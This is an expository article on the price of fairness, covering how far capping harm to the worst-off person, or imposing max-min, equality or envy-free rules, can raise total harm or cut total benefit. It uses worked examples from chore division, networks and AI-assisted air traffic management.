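# How Much Total Welfare Is Lost When an AI System Must Cap the Harm to the Worst-Off Person, and Whether the Loss Is Bounded

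## What is being capped, and what is being lost?

The *price of fairness* is the total welfare a group gives up when decisions made for it must follow a rule that protects each member. Researchers in operations research (the mathematics of scheduling, routing and allocation) and computer science have studied it under that name since about 2009, mostly to find out how large the loss can get in problems such as dividing network bandwidth, landing slots or chores. The same question applies to an AI system that makes or recommends decisions for many people at once. If its operator forbids it to harm any one person beyond some limit, the total harm to the people it serves may be greater than it would otherwise have been. How much greater can it be, and is the increase bounded?

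A *stakeholder* is a person, or a group treated as one unit, whose welfare the decision affects, and n is the number of stakeholders. Every available decision x leaves stakeholder i with some *disutility*, or harm, written dᵢ(x). This is a non-negative number for how badly x turns out for i, on a scale that allows comparison between stakeholders. That last condition is a strong one. Minutes of delay and dollars of cost meet it easily enough; pain and lost opportunity are much harder to put on a common scale. Once the numbers exist, though, adding them up gives the *total harm* of a decision, and the *utilitarian optimum* is the decision that makes this total as small as possible:

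minimise d₁(x) + d₂(x) + … + dₙ(x) over all available x.

A *cap* is a limit t on harm that no stakeholder may exceed. The decision-maker still wants the smallest total, but has fewer decisions to choose from:

minimise d₁(x) + d₂(x) + … + dₙ(x), subject to dᵢ(x) ≤ t for every i.

### Ten people and two plans

Suppose a decision affects ten people and there are only two plans. Plan A causes 10 units of harm to one person and none to the other nine, for a total of 10. Plan B causes 4 units to each person, for a total of 40. Without a cap, plan A is better because it causes less total harm. A cap of 7 units per person rules out plan A and leaves plan B. The *loss ratio* of the cap is the smallest total harm achievable with it divided by the smallest achievable without it, which here is 40 / 10 = 4.

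| Cap | Plans that meet it | Smallest total harm | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | A and B | 10 | 1 |
| from 4 to just under 10 | B | 40 | 4 |
| under 4 | none | – | – |

The cap reduces the protected person's harm from 10 units to 4, a gain of 6. It also raises the harm to each of the other nine people from 0 to 4, a combined loss of 36. A cap of 9.9 would cause the same loss of total welfare as a cap of 4, because no available option leaves the worst-off person with a harm between 4 and 10.

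In every problem, lowering the cap can only rule out decisions, so the smallest achievable total never falls as the cap gets tighter, and the price is never below 1. The price equals 1 whenever the utilitarian optimum already keeps the worst-off person within the cap. The *tightest feasible cap* is the lowest limit that some available decision can satisfy for everyone at once. Each decision has a largest individual harm, and the tightest feasible cap is the smallest of these. In the example, the largest individual harm is 10 under plan A and 4 under plan B, so the tightest feasible cap is 4.

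The total welfare lost to a cap can differ greatly depending on whether the cap applies to individuals or to groups. If the ten people are split into two groups of five and the cap applies to each group's combined harm, plan A gives the groups harms of 10 and 0, while plan B gives them 20 and 20. The tightest feasible cap is then 10. Plan A meets it, so the cap causes no loss of total welfare, but it also does nothing for the one person who bears all the harm, because it limits only each group's total.

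### What a cap does not require

A cap can resemble several rules that people call "fair" without being the same as any of them. The closest is *max-min fairness*, which makes the worst-off stakeholder as well off as possible, then the second worst-off, and so on. In effect, it sets the cap at its tightest feasible value and then improves the outcomes of the other stakeholders in turn. It picks plan B over plan A whatever the limit, even if the limit is 12, which plan A would satisfy.

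The "keeps going" part can be expensive. Take two other plans for ten people. One puts 4 units on each of two people and nothing on the rest, for a total of 8. The other puts 4 units on one person and 3 on each of the remaining nine, for a total of 31. Both meet a cap of 4, and a decision-maker who only has to respect the cap will choose the total of 8. Max-min fairness demands the total of 31, because the worst-off person fares the same either way and the second worst-off has 3 instead of 4. So max-min fairness is the extreme case of a cap, and it can cost more than even the tightest cap does. (Some versions first rescale. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, in *The Price of Fairness*, measure each stakeholder's benefit as a fraction of the most that this stakeholder could get under any allocation.)

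*Equality* requires every stakeholder to bear the same harm, but it doesn't limit how large that harm may be. Under a cap of 7 units per person, a plan that puts 10 units on each of ten people is equal but breaks the cap for everyone. A plan that puts 6 units on one person and none on the others satisfies the cap, even though it is unequal.

*The efficiency of fair division*, by Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, uses "chores" to mean burdens that a group has to divide among its members. An allocation of chores is *envy-free* if no player would suffer less, by that player's own estimate, after swapping bundles with another. The test only makes sense where bundles can be swapped, as when two airlines exchange landing slots. It doesn't apply to harms such as a missed diagnosis, which a patient cannot exchange with another patient.

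Where bundles exist, envy-freeness and caps are connected. Caragiannis and colleagues scale each player's harm so that doing all the chores alone would count as 1, and they call an allocation "proportional" if nobody bears more than 1/n, which amounts to a cap of t = 1/n. Every envy-free allocation meets this cap. A player who envies nobody considers their own bundle no worse than any of the n bundles, and by their count the bundles add up to 1, so their own is at most 1/n. With three or more players, an allocation can meet the cap without being envy-free. For example, among three players, one who bears 1/3 and counts the other two bundles as 0 and 2/3 is within the cap but envies the player whose bundle they count as 0.

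### Three ways to state the loss

The price of 4 in the ten-person example is a *ratio*, and the same loss as an *absolute amount* is 40 − 10 = 30 units of harm. A ratio has no unit, so it is easy to compare across problems, but it can mislead because a ratio of 4 may stand for thirty extra minutes in a queue or for thirty extra deaths. An absolute amount keeps its unit but depends on the size of the problem. If some decision harms nobody, calculating the ratio would mean dividing by zero. Such a decision satisfies every cap, so the sensible convention is to set the ratio to 1.

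The *efficiency loss* is the fraction of the largest achievable total benefit that the decision-maker gives up by following the rule. Calculating it requires measuring benefit instead of harm. Suppose that each of the ten people starts with 10 units of well-being and that harm subtracts from this. Plan A then leaves a total of 90 and plan B a total of 60. The cap of 7 on harm becomes a floor of 3 on benefit, and the efficiency loss is 30 / 90, or one third. The same 30-unit difference quadruples total harm and reduces total benefit by one third.

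The literature uses "price of fairness" for both kinds of figure. Bertsimas and colleagues define it as the share of the optimal benefit that is lost, a number between 0 and 1 where 0 is best. Caragiannis and colleagues define it as a ratio that is never below 1, which is optimal benefit divided by fair benefit for goods, and fair harm divided by optimal harm for chores. For benefits, a share s corresponds to a ratio of 1/(1 − s), so a loss of one third is a ratio of 1.5. For harms, converting between the two also requires knowing how much benefit there was to begin with.

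The price is 4 in the example above but may be higher in other problems, so researchers prove *worst-case bounds*. These are limits on the price, or on the share, that hold for every problem in a stated class, such as all divisions of chores among n people. Proving a bound requires an argument that covers the whole class, but examples are enough to show that it is *tight*, meaning that problems in the class reach it or come arbitrarily close, so it cannot be improved. The two plans above show that no valid bound on the price covering such ten-person problems can be lower than 4. The class also has to leave out problems in which no allocation satisfies the rule. For example, if ten people face a single chore that they cannot split, one person must do all of it, and no allocation keeps everyone to 1/10. Caragiannis and colleagues explicitly exclude such cases.

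A tight bound shows that a bad problem exists, but not how often such problems arise. "Bounded" can mean that the loss has a limit for each fixed number of people, n, even if that limit rises as n grows, or that a single limit holds for every n. The difference hardly matters for a committee of five, but it matters a great deal for a system with a hundred million users, because the general bounds in both papers depend on n.

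### From air traffic to AI

Bertsimas and colleagues took their motivating example from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control. When a storm cuts the capacity of an airport or a stretch of airspace, the FAA has to reschedule flights, and some are delayed. In the twelve months to September 2008, such delays totalled 138 million minutes and cost US passenger airlines an estimated $10 billion in direct operating costs. Operations researchers had developed several methods for minimising the total cost of delay, but most went unused. According to Bertsimas and colleagues, the ostensible reason was that the new schedules were unfair, since some airlines would have gained while others would have done worse than under existing practice. Their paper sets out to measure how much would be lost overall by making the schedules fair.

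*A General Approach to Equity in Traffic Flow Management and Its Application* (Vossen, Ball and colleagues, 2003) reports that the FAA traditionally gave flights priority on a "first-come, first-served" basis, and that later procedures instead based allocations on the airlines' original schedules. The FAA's idea of fairness was neither a cap nor max-min fairness. A queue determines which flight goes next but doesn't limit how long the last one may wait.

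Caragiannis and colleagues, who came to the subject from computer science, presented a first version of their paper at a workshop in 2009, the year Bertsimas and colleagues submitted theirs. Both groups had a model in older work on the *price of anarchy*, which compares the outcome when everyone acts selfishly with the best outcome a coordinator could arrange. The price of fairness instead assumes a decision-maker who knows everyone's welfare and has full control, so the whole loss comes from the fairness rule. Caragiannis and colleagues see a closer parallel in the *price of stability*, which uses the best of the selfish outcomes, because they measure the loss at the best allocation the fairness rule permits. The price of a cap, as defined above, is also measured at the best permitted allocation.

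Air traffic now also provides a plain case of an AI system that faces the choice. In September 2026 the FAA began using SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) around Washington, D.C., and in November it extended the tool to all 22 of its en route control centers. According to *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026), the software combines about 200 streams of data on weather, traffic, flight paths and staffing to spot congestion before it forms. FAA specialists turn its analysis into scheduling recommendations, and managers at each facility decide whether to follow them. The initial plan was to use the tool to reschedule flights cancelled because of bad weather, according to *US FAA head meets with airline CEOS on plan to cut flight* (Shepardson, 2026).

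If one unit of harm is half an hour of delay, the ten-person example describes a recommendation that such a tool might have to make. Ten flights are waiting, and one of them cannot take off until either the wind changes or the airport reverses the direction of its runway. Waiting for the wind delays that flight by five hours and the others not at all. Reversing the runway now delays all ten flights by two hours each. A tool that minimises total delay will recommend waiting for the wind. A tool that caps each flight's delay at three and a half hours will recommend the reversal, which raises the total delay from five hours to twenty.

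Airlines had a similar worry before the launch. They feared that SMART would increase cancellations and rescheduling in the name of relieving bottlenecks, according to Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed after Trump FAA's spiffy new tool panicked* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico. Ryan reports that, in early results, 180 rerouted flights saved an average of ten minutes each. A few of those flights could still have done badly, and the average leaves out flights that the FAA did not reroute. Neither Ryan nor Shepardson says how SMART weighs total delay against the delay of the worst-hit flight, or whether it caps that flight's delay.

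## How large can the loss be when it is counted in harm?

Capping individual harm raises the minimum total harm by a factor of less than n, the number of stakeholders, as long as there are at least two stakeholders and some available decision meets the cap. For example, if a storm leaves ten flights waiting, a tool that caps each flight's delay can find a schedule whose total delay is less than ten times the minimum possible without the cap. The bound holds for any kind of decision, provided that everyone has the same cap and nobody's harm is negative.

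### Why the price is below n

Take a cap t that at least one available decision meets.

1. Under the cap nobody bears more than t, so the n stakeholders together bear at most nt.
2. If a utilitarian optimum already meets the cap, the price is 1. Otherwise someone bears more than t at the utilitarian optimum. Everyone else's harm is zero or more, so the unconstrained total is also more than t.
3. Dividing a total of at most nt by a total of more than t gives a price below n.

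(If t is zero, the decision that meets the cap harms nobody, and the price is 1 by convention.) The same steps show that the absolute loss is less than nt − t, or (n − 1)t.

In the ten-person example, the cap of 4 multiplied total harm by 4 and added 30 units, against limits of 10 and 36. The example falls below both limits because plan A puts 10 units on one person, while the proof relies only on that person bearing more than 4. If plan A put 4.01 units on that person and plan B still put 4 on each of the ten, the cap would multiply total harm by 40 / 4.01, or about 9.98. In general, one available decision may put slightly more than t on one person and nothing on the rest, while the only alternative puts t on everyone. As the excess over t shrinks, the factor by which the cap multiplies total harm approaches n, so the bound of n is tight.

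In this near-worst case, the cap spares one person 0.01 units of harm and adds 4 units to each of the other nine. The ratio of total harm with the cap to total harm without it can come this close to n only if the person above the cap was barely above it and the capped decision leaves that person hardly better off.

With a hundred million users, this bound allows the cap to multiply total harm by up to a hundred million, so it guarantees little. The bound is smaller if many people are above the cap at the utilitarian optimum. If k of the n people are above a cap of t, total harm without the cap is more than kt. Total harm with the cap is at most nt, so the cap multiplies total harm by less than n/k. If a million of the hundred million users would bear more than the cap allows, that factor is below 100.

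All of this holds whatever decisions are available. The proof doesn't require a *convex outcome set*, meaning one that contains every weighted average of its members, so it covers a choice between only two plans as well as the division of a resource into arbitrarily small shares.

The bound also covers max-min fairness, even though that rule can cost more than the tightest feasible cap. The reason is a chain of inequalities that Heydrich and van Stee, in *Dividing Connected Chores Fairly*, use for equal divisions. Let y be the max-min decision and x the utilitarian optimum. Then

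total harm of y ≤ n × (worst-off person's harm in y) ≤ n × (worst-off person's harm in x) ≤ n × total harm of x.

The middle step holds because no decision treats its worst-off person better than y does.

### Personal caps and negative harms

An operator might want to protect some people more than others. Suppose one of two flights is carrying a donor organ and may be at most 5 minutes late, while the other may be up to 600 minutes late. The system can either delay the organ flight by 6 minutes and the other flight not at all, or get the organ flight away on time and delay the other by 600 minutes. Only the second option meets both caps, so the caps increase the total delay from 6 minutes to 600, a factor of 100, even with just two stakeholders.

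When each person i has their own cap tᵢ, the total under the caps is at most the sum of all the caps. If the utilitarian optimum violates person k's cap, the unconstrained total is more than tₖ. The price is therefore below

(t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ) / tₖ.

For the two flights, this is 605 / 5 = 121. No limit holds for every choice of caps, because raising the second flight's cap raises the figure indefinitely.

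Measuring each flight's delay as a fraction of its own cap, so that everyone's cap is 1, restores the factor n. But the decision-maker is then adding up fractions of caps instead of minutes. Six minutes for the organ flight now count as 1.2 and 600 minutes for the other flight count as 1, so the second option is the utilitarian optimum and the cap causes no loss. Whether the cap appears to cause a large loss therefore depends on whether a minute of delay counts the same for both flights.

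The second step of the proof can fail when some harms are negative, meaning that some people benefit. Suppose that one plan harms one person by 5 units and benefits another by 4.9, for a total harm of 0.1, while the alternative harms both by 4. A cap of 4 rules out the first plan and raises total harm from 0.1 to 8, a ratio of 80. If the benefit in the first plan were 5 or more, the unconstrained total would be zero or negative and the ratio would be meaningless. This matters for any system whose decisions help most people and hurt a few, because the benefits and harms can offset each other and leave a total near zero.

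The absolute loss is bounded in both cases. With personal caps, it is less than the sum of everyone's caps except person k's. If no one's benefit can exceed b, it is less than (n − 1)(t + b). In the last example, that limit is 8.9 units and the actual loss is 7.9.

### What chores add to the general bound

Dividing chores is a more natural problem than a worst case built from two artificial plans, because the harms come from who does what, and the decision-maker can choose any assignment. The "proportional" rule of Caragiannis and colleagues caps each person's harm at 1/n on their scale, so the lowest total harm under the rule is at most n times the lowest possible without it. Their constructions show how close to n this ratio can get when dividing chores.

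The full loss remains when chores are indivisible, meaning that one player must do all of each chore. Here is their construction for three players and five chores, rescaled so that each player's disutilities add up to 300 and the cap is 100.

| | Chore 1 | Chore 2 | Chore 3 | Chore 4 | Chore 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1 | 1 | 102 | 98 | 98 |
| Player 2 | 1 | 1 | 102 | 98 | 98 |
| Player 3 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 1 | 1 |

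The least harmful assignment gives chores 1 and 2 to players 1 and 2, and the rest to player 3. The total harm is 104, of which player 3 bears 102, just over the cap. Under the cap, only player 3 can do chore 3, since it would harm either of the others by 102. That brings player 3 to the cap, so players 1 and 2 must each do one of chores 4 and 5, for a harm of 98 each. With the small chores included, the total is 298, which is 298 / 104, or about 2.87, times the minimum. With n players and 2n − 1 chores of this kind, this ratio approaches n as the harm from the small chores shrinks.

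Divisible chores are more forgiving, because the decision-maker can relieve an overloaded player of only the excess. Caragiannis and colleagues show that the highest possible price is between (n + 1)²/(4n) and n. The lower figure comes from a problem with two chores:

- Each of the first n − 1 players has disutility 1 for chore 1 and 0 for chore 2.
- Player n has disutility 2/(n + 1) for chore 1 and (n − 1)/(n + 1) for chore 2.

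Without the cap, player n does all of chore 1, somebody else does chore 2 at no cost, and the total cost is 2/(n + 1). Player n bears all of this cost, which exceeds the cap of 1/n. Under the cap, player n can do only a fraction (n + 1)/(2n) of chore 1, which costs exactly 1/n. The others share the remaining (n − 1)/(2n) at full cost. The new total is 1/n + (n − 1)/(2n) = (n + 1)/(2n), which is (n + 1)²/(4n) times the total without the cap.

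For two players this lower bound is 9/8, and Caragiannis and colleagues prove that no two-player problem exceeds it. For ten players it is about 3, well below the upper bound of 10. For large n it is roughly n/4, so the worst case still grows with the number of players even when the work can be split.

With two people, a cap can increase total harm much more if each person must receive one connected piece of the work. Heydrich and van Stee have in mind gardeners who each want to look after a single area. In a garden shaped like a strip, one gardener might mind only a very short stretch in the exact middle, while the other dislikes every metre equally. The least harmful division gives the second gardener slightly more than half the strip, including all of that stretch, for a total harm just above 1/2. A cap of 1/2 moves the boundary to the exact middle, so each gardener bears 1/2 and the total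 nearly doubles to 1. If they could work on scattered pieces, the cap would add no harm in this example. The least harmful division would give the second gardener only the short middle stretch and the first gardener everything else, for a total close to zero, with both well within the cap.

### Equality and envy-freeness can cost without limit

Equality and envy-freeness compare people with one another. Suppose one plan harms one of two people by 0.01 units and the other not at all, while the alternative harms both by 5. Requiring equality rules out the first plan and so multiplies total harm by 10 / 0.01 = 1,000. This factor grows without limit as the 0.01 shrinks toward zero. A cap of 5 allows the first plan, so its factor is 1.

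The same thing happens with indivisible chores, according to Caragiannis and colleagues. The price of equality has no limit with two or more players, and the price of envy-freeness has none with three or more. Their example for envy-freeness, with three players and disutilities rescaled to add up to 6, is this:

| | Chore 1 | Chore 2 | Chore 3 | Chore 4 | Chore 5 | Chore 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
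| Player 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 2 | 2 | 1.99 |
| Player 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Player 1 can do the last three chores without harm, player 2 can do chore 3 with a harm of 0.01, and players 2 and 3 don't mind the first two chores. The total harm is 0.01. But player 2 envies player 3, who has no chores that player 2 would dislike. To end the envy, either somebody else must do chore 3, or player 3 must do something that player 2 dislikes. Either way, the total harm is at least 1, a hundred times the original total. The corresponding cap is 2 per player, and the original assignment easily meets it.

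The table below gives the highest possible prices for three or more players. The results for connected pieces are from Heydrich and van Stee. They proved that the highest price of the cap is between n/2 and n, and they credit other researchers with showing that it is exactly n.

| Rule | Divisible chores | Divisible, one connected piece each | Indivisible chores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 1/n | between (n + 1)²/(4n) and n | n | n |
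| Equality | n | n | no limit |
| Envy-freeness | at least (n + 1)²/(4n) | no limit | no limit |

Heydrich and van Stee explain the difference by noting that envy depends on how a player values other people's pieces, whereas equality and the cap depend only on how each player values their own. This explanation fits divisible chores, but it can't be complete, because requiring equality can also cause an unlimited loss when the chores are indivisible.

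The proof of the factor-n bound gives a more general explanation. If the utilitarian optimum breaks an absolute cap, somebody bears more than t, so the total harm must also exceed t. But the optimum can violate equality or envy-freeness even when the total is almost zero, and a difference of 0.01 is enough to require a remedy that adds a lot of harm. For divisible chores, however, equality multiplies the total by at most n, because the work can be shared equally without anyone bearing more than the worst-off person did before.

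### Do weaker comparative rules help?

Exact envy-freeness is often impossible with indivisible chores. If two people face one chore, whoever does it will envy the other. Researchers have therefore turned to weaker rules. The best known is *envy-freeness up to one chore* (EF1), under which nobody would envy anyone else after dropping some single chore from their own bundle. *Fairness Criteria for Allocating Indivisible Chores* (Sun, Chen and Doan, 2021) shows that, for two people, the least total harm possible under EF1 is at most 5/4 of the least possible without it. For three or more people, this ratio again has no limit. A stricter version, EFX, requires the envy to disappear whichever chore the person drops. Its worst-case ratio is 2 for two people and has no limit for three or more.

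The loss is bounded for a given number of people, n, if nobody may bear more than twice their *maximin share*. A person's maximin share is the smallest burden they could give the worst bundle if they divided all the chores into n bundles themselves. Sun and colleagues show that, in the worst case, this rule multiplies the minimum total harm by a factor between (n + 3)/6 and n. Personal caps in general can raise it by any factor, but these caps can't differ as widely because each person's burden from all the chores is scaled to 1. A maximin share is therefore at least 1/n, so if the allocation with the least total harm breaks someone's cap, that person bears more than 2/n. Since nobody can bear more than 1, the total under the caps is at most n, which puts the factor below n²/2. Sun and colleagues' argument lowers this bound to n.

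A finite bound on the loss may also hide the fact that the cap is sometimes impossible to meet. *Allocating Contiguous Blocks of Indivisible Chores Fairly* (Sun and Li, 2024) studies chores arranged in a row, where each person must take an unbroken run. It compares the worst-off person's burden with and without each fairness rule. A cap of 1/n does not increase that burden in problems where the cap can be met, while the maximin-share rule can multiply it by n/2. The maximin-share rule appears more harmful, even though every allocation that meets the cap also meets that rule, because the figure for the cap leaves out the hard problems, in which no allocation meets it. The factor-n bound likewise offers no guarantee to an operator whose chosen cap turns out to be infeasible.

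Comparative rules can add little harm if jobs burden people similarly enough. *Allocating Chores with Restricted Additive Costs* (Lin, Wu and Zhou, 2026) considers reviewers who must share out a pile of papers. Each paper takes the same effort for every reviewer, except those who asked for it, who don't mind reading it at all. The price of EFX is then exactly 2, however many reviewers there are. This result depends heavily on the assumption about effort, which rules out a job whose harm is 0.01 to one person and 1 to another. All the unlimited prices above rely on jobs like that.

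Timing can make matters worse. Teh (2026), in *Closing Gaps in Temporal Fair Division for Chores*, requires EF1 to hold after every chore, when chores arrive in a known order and nobody can hand one back. Even for two people the price then has no limit. In Teh's example, five chores arrive in turn:

| | Chore 1 | Chore 2 | Chore 3 | Chore 4 | Chore 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2,998 |
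| Person 2 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 |

The assignment with the lowest total burden gives chores 1, 3 and 4 to person 1 and the other two to person 2, for a total of 3.02 units. But after the fourth chore, person 1's burden is 1.01 units even with one chore removed, while person 2's chores would burden person 1 by only 1 unit. This excess of 0.01 breaks the rule, and the only way to avoid it is to give person 2 a chore with a burden of 1,000 units. If the rule allowed a 1 per cent excess, it would add nothing to the total burden. A cap on each person's accumulated burden avoids this problem because burdens only grow as chores arrive, so an assignment that meets the cap at the end has met it all along.

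Papers that report a price of fairness do not always measure the same loss. *Strict Fairness at What Cost?* (Castiglioni, Chen and Li, 2026) studies an employer who assigns tasks and pays each worker a share of the reward if the task succeeds. Requiring that no worker envy another's tasks and pay can reduce the employer's revenue by an unlimited factor. If the employer may also subsidize envious workers, the worst-case factor is finite but grows roughly like nⁿ for n workers, which is about ten billion for ten workers. A subsidy reduces the employer's revenue but benefits the worker who receives it, so neither result measures the loss to the whole group, and neither contradicts the factor n for a cap.

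Even when a price measures total harm, an infinite price can correspond to a modest loss. Li, Sun and Xing (2024), in *A Fair Allocation is Approximately Optimal for Indivisible Chores, or Is It?*, measured the increase in total disutility as a difference instead of a ratio, with each person's disutility for all the chores scaled to 1. EF1, whose price is infinite for three or more people, never adds more than 1 to the total. A cap of 1/n has about the same worst case, since the (n − 1)t limit keeps its increase below 1 − 1/n. The ratios for the two rules differ so much because EF1 can add to the total when it is almost zero, and the cap cannot. Some comparative rules cause large losses on either measure. If each person's burden, after dropping any one of their own chores, must be no greater than anyone else's, the increase can approach n, which is the total disutility if every person did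 all the chores alone.

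## How large can the loss be when it is counted in benefit?

When an AI system allocates things people want, such as bandwidth or machine time, it is more natural to count benefit than harm. The cap on harm then becomes a floor on the worst-off person's benefit, and the loss is measured as a share of the largest achievable total benefit. If nobody's benefit is negative, that share can't exceed 100 per cent, so the open question is how close it can get.

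The main result comes from Bertsimas and colleagues. Call the most that a person could get under any available decision that person's *maximum*. If the outcome set is convex and all n people have the same maximum, max-min fairness gives up at most

1 − 4n/(n + 1)²

of the largest achievable total. This bound is tight for every n from two upwards. (The outcome set must also be *compact*, meaning that benefits have a limit and the set includes its own boundary. This just ensures that a best decision exists.)

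Suppose two people share a machine for one hour. The first person's job takes half an hour and the second person's takes the whole hour. Each job is worth 1 unit when finished and a proportionate amount when partly finished. The utilitarian optimum is to finish the first job and spend the remaining half hour on the second, for a total of 1.5. Max-min fairness gives the first person 20 minutes and the second 40, which completes two thirds of each job, for a total of 4/3. The loss is one ninth of the utilitarian total, or 11.1 per cent, which is the largest possible for any problem with two people who have the same maximum benefit.

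The worst case gets much worse as the group grows. In this table everyone's maximum is 1.

| People | Largest total | Total under max-min fairness | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 11.1% |
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 25% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 36% |
| 5 | 3 | 1.67 | 44.4% |
| 10 | 5.5 | 1.82 | 66.9% |
| 100 | 50.5 | 1.98 | 96.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000.5 | just under 2 | 99.9996% |

The largest total grows with the number of people, while the total under max-min fairness never reaches 2.

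Bertsimas and colleagues point out that these losses are much smaller than a crude estimate would suggest, at least for small groups. If the n people take turns being the favourite for equal shares of the time, everyone gets at least 1/n of their maximum, so the total is at least 1. The largest total can't be more than n, so the crude estimate is that the loss is at most 1 − 1/n, which is 50 per cent for two people and 80 per cent for five. The theorem lowers these figures to 11.1 and 44.4 per cent. For a million people it lowers the figure only from 99.9999 to 99.9996 per cent, a reduction too small to be useful.

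According to Bertsimas and colleagues, convexity holds if people share divisible resources, may leave some of them unused, and benefit only from their own shares, with constant or diminishing returns. It can also hold for indivisible resources if the decision-maker uses a lottery and counts expected benefits. If there are only a few fixed plans and no lottery, the bound fails even for two people.

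Diminishing returns can make the loss disappear. In an example from the same paper, two people divide two resources, with one unit of each available, and each person's benefit is the square root of the total amount they receive. A person who received everything would get a benefit of about 1.41. An equal split gives each person a benefit of 1, for a total of 2. This is the largest total achievable, so the fair division loses no benefit.

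### Why the loss cannot be larger

The proof depends on φ (phi), the largest benefit that everyone can have at once when each person's maximum is 1. In the machine example, φ is 2/3. When φ is large, max-min fairness guarantees a large total. A small φ means that people's interests must conflict, which also limits the total the utilitarian optimum can achieve.

1. Taking turns gives everyone at least 1/n, so φ lies between 1/n and 1.
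2. Max-min fairness gives everyone at least φ, so its total is at least nφ.
3. No decision gives everyone more than φ, so the point at which everyone gets exactly φ lies on the edge of the outcome set. Because the set is convex, a flat surface called a *supporting hyperplane* can touch it at that point with the whole set on one side. In algebra, there are weights g₁, …, gₙ, none of them negative and together adding up to 1, such that every achievable list of benefits u₁, …, uₙ satisfies g₁u₁ + … + gₙuₙ ≤ φ. (This step lets people throw benefit away, which affects neither of the totals under comparison.)
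4. Some decision gives person j the full benefit of 1. Putting that decision into the inequality shows that gⱼ is at most φ.
5. Call 1 − uⱼ the shortfall of person j. Since the weights add up to 1, the weighted sum of the shortfalls is at least 1 − φ. No weight exceeds φ, so the plain sum of the shortfalls is at least (1 − φ)/φ, or 1/φ − 1. Total benefit is n minus this sum, so no decision achieves more than n + 1 − 1/φ.
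6. Max-min fairness therefore keeps at least nφ / (n + 1 − 1/φ) of the largest total. Writing z for 1/φ turns this into n / (z(n + 1 − z)). The factors z and n + 1 − z add up to n + 1, so their product is largest when both equal (n + 1)/2. At that point the share is 4n/(n + 1)², and the loss is the rest.

(Bertsimas and colleagues reach the limit in step 5 by solving a knapsack problem, which asks how to pack the most value into a limited space. Adding up shortfalls is a shortcut to the same limit.)

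The weights in step 3 measure how much each person's benefit takes away from the others. In the machine example they are 1/3 and 2/3, because the second job needs twice as much machine time as the first. Step 5 then limits the total to 2 + 1 − 3/2 = 1.5, which the utilitarian optimum achieves.

Step 6 is more useful than the finished theorem to a decision-maker who knows φ. The loss is never more than 1 − φ, because the total under max-min fairness is at least nφ and the largest total is at most n. If a system serves a million people and could guarantee each of them half of their maximum, the loss is at most 50 per cent. If it could guarantee nine tenths, the loss is at most 10 per cent.

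The worst case occurs when φ is 2/(n + 1). For a million people, the best possible guarantee is then about two millionths of each person's maximum, so a decision-maker would give up nearly all the achievable benefit to guarantee each person almost nothing. The 99.9996 per cent in the table is a correct worst case, but it comes from problems in which hardly anyone would want the tightest floor.

### Five flows on three links

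Bertsimas and colleagues show that the bound is tight with an ordinary problem from communication networks. Three links are connected in a row, and each can carry 1 unit of traffic. Five clients send data over them, and each client's benefit is the rate at which they can send it. Three clients have short routes, each over a different link, and the other two have long routes over all three links.

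Every client has the same maximum rate of 1, which it could reach if the others sent nothing. The utilitarian optimum gives each short route its whole link and the long routes nothing, for a total of 3. Under max-min fairness, each link carries one short route and both long ones, so all five clients get a rate of 1/3. The total is 5/3, and the loss is 4/9 of the utilitarian total, or 44.4 per cent.

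The loss comes from the capacity that long routes use. Together the two long routes carry 2/3 of a unit, but they occupy 2/3 of a unit on every link, which displaces 2 units of short-route traffic. The net loss is 2 − 2/3 = 4/3, which is the gap between 3 and 5/3.

To see what the worst case depends on, we can keep five clients and vary the number of links, y. There are then y short routes and 5 − y long ones.

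| Links | Short routes | Long routes | Largest total | Total under max-min fairness | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.25 | 37.5% |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1.67 | 44.4% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0% |

With one link, every route uses the same capacity, so the total is the same whoever gets it. With five links, clients don't compete for capacity. The loss is greatest when about half the clients need little capacity and the other half need a lot.

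*On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2012) describes the same pattern for any single resource shared by people who need different amounts of it. For example, a specialist might have a 50-hour week and 99 people waiting, 50 with simple problems that take an hour each and 49 with hard problems that take 50 hours each. The utilitarian optimum solves all 50 simple problems. Max-min fairness gives everyone one fiftieth of the time they need, which is 72 seconds for a simple problem and an hour for a hard one. The hard problems take up 49 of the 50 hours, and the total benefit falls from 50 to 1.98, a loss of 96 per cent.

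This example also shows how much the theorem depends on its assumptions. It treats solving one fiftieth of a problem as providing one fiftieth of the benefit. That is reasonable for data rates, but 72 seconds with a specialist may be worth nothing. If a partial answer has no value, the outcome set is no longer convex unless the specialist chooses whom to help by lottery.

### The theorem covers weaker floors too

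An operator is more likely to impose a floor than full max-min fairness, and the theorem also covers that case. If the floor is the same fraction of each person's maximum and some available decision can meet it, the max-min allocation meets it too. The loss from the floor is therefore never larger than the loss from max-min fairness.

The bound can't be any lower when the floor is as high as possible. In the network with three links, a floor of 1/3 forces each of the three routes on every link to take exactly 1/3, so only the max-min allocation is possible and the loss is the full 44.4 per cent.

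The theorem's limit requires the floor to be the same for everyone. If the specialist's employer guarantees a complete solution to one person with a hard problem, that person takes up the whole week, and the total benefit is 1 instead of 50. The loss is 98 per cent, which is more than the theorem's limit of 96 per cent for 99 people. Guaranteeing a lot to one person who takes a long time to help can therefore lose more total benefit than treating everyone equally.

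### When some people have more to gain

So far everyone has had the same maximum. If the maxima differ, max-min fairness as Bertsimas and colleagues define it still compares fractions of each person's maximum, while the total adds up everyone's actual benefit. Their bound on the loss becomes

1 − (4n/(n + 1)²) × (average maximum / largest maximum).

When the maxima are equal, the last factor is 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one. The factor grows with the gap between the average person and the person with the most to gain.

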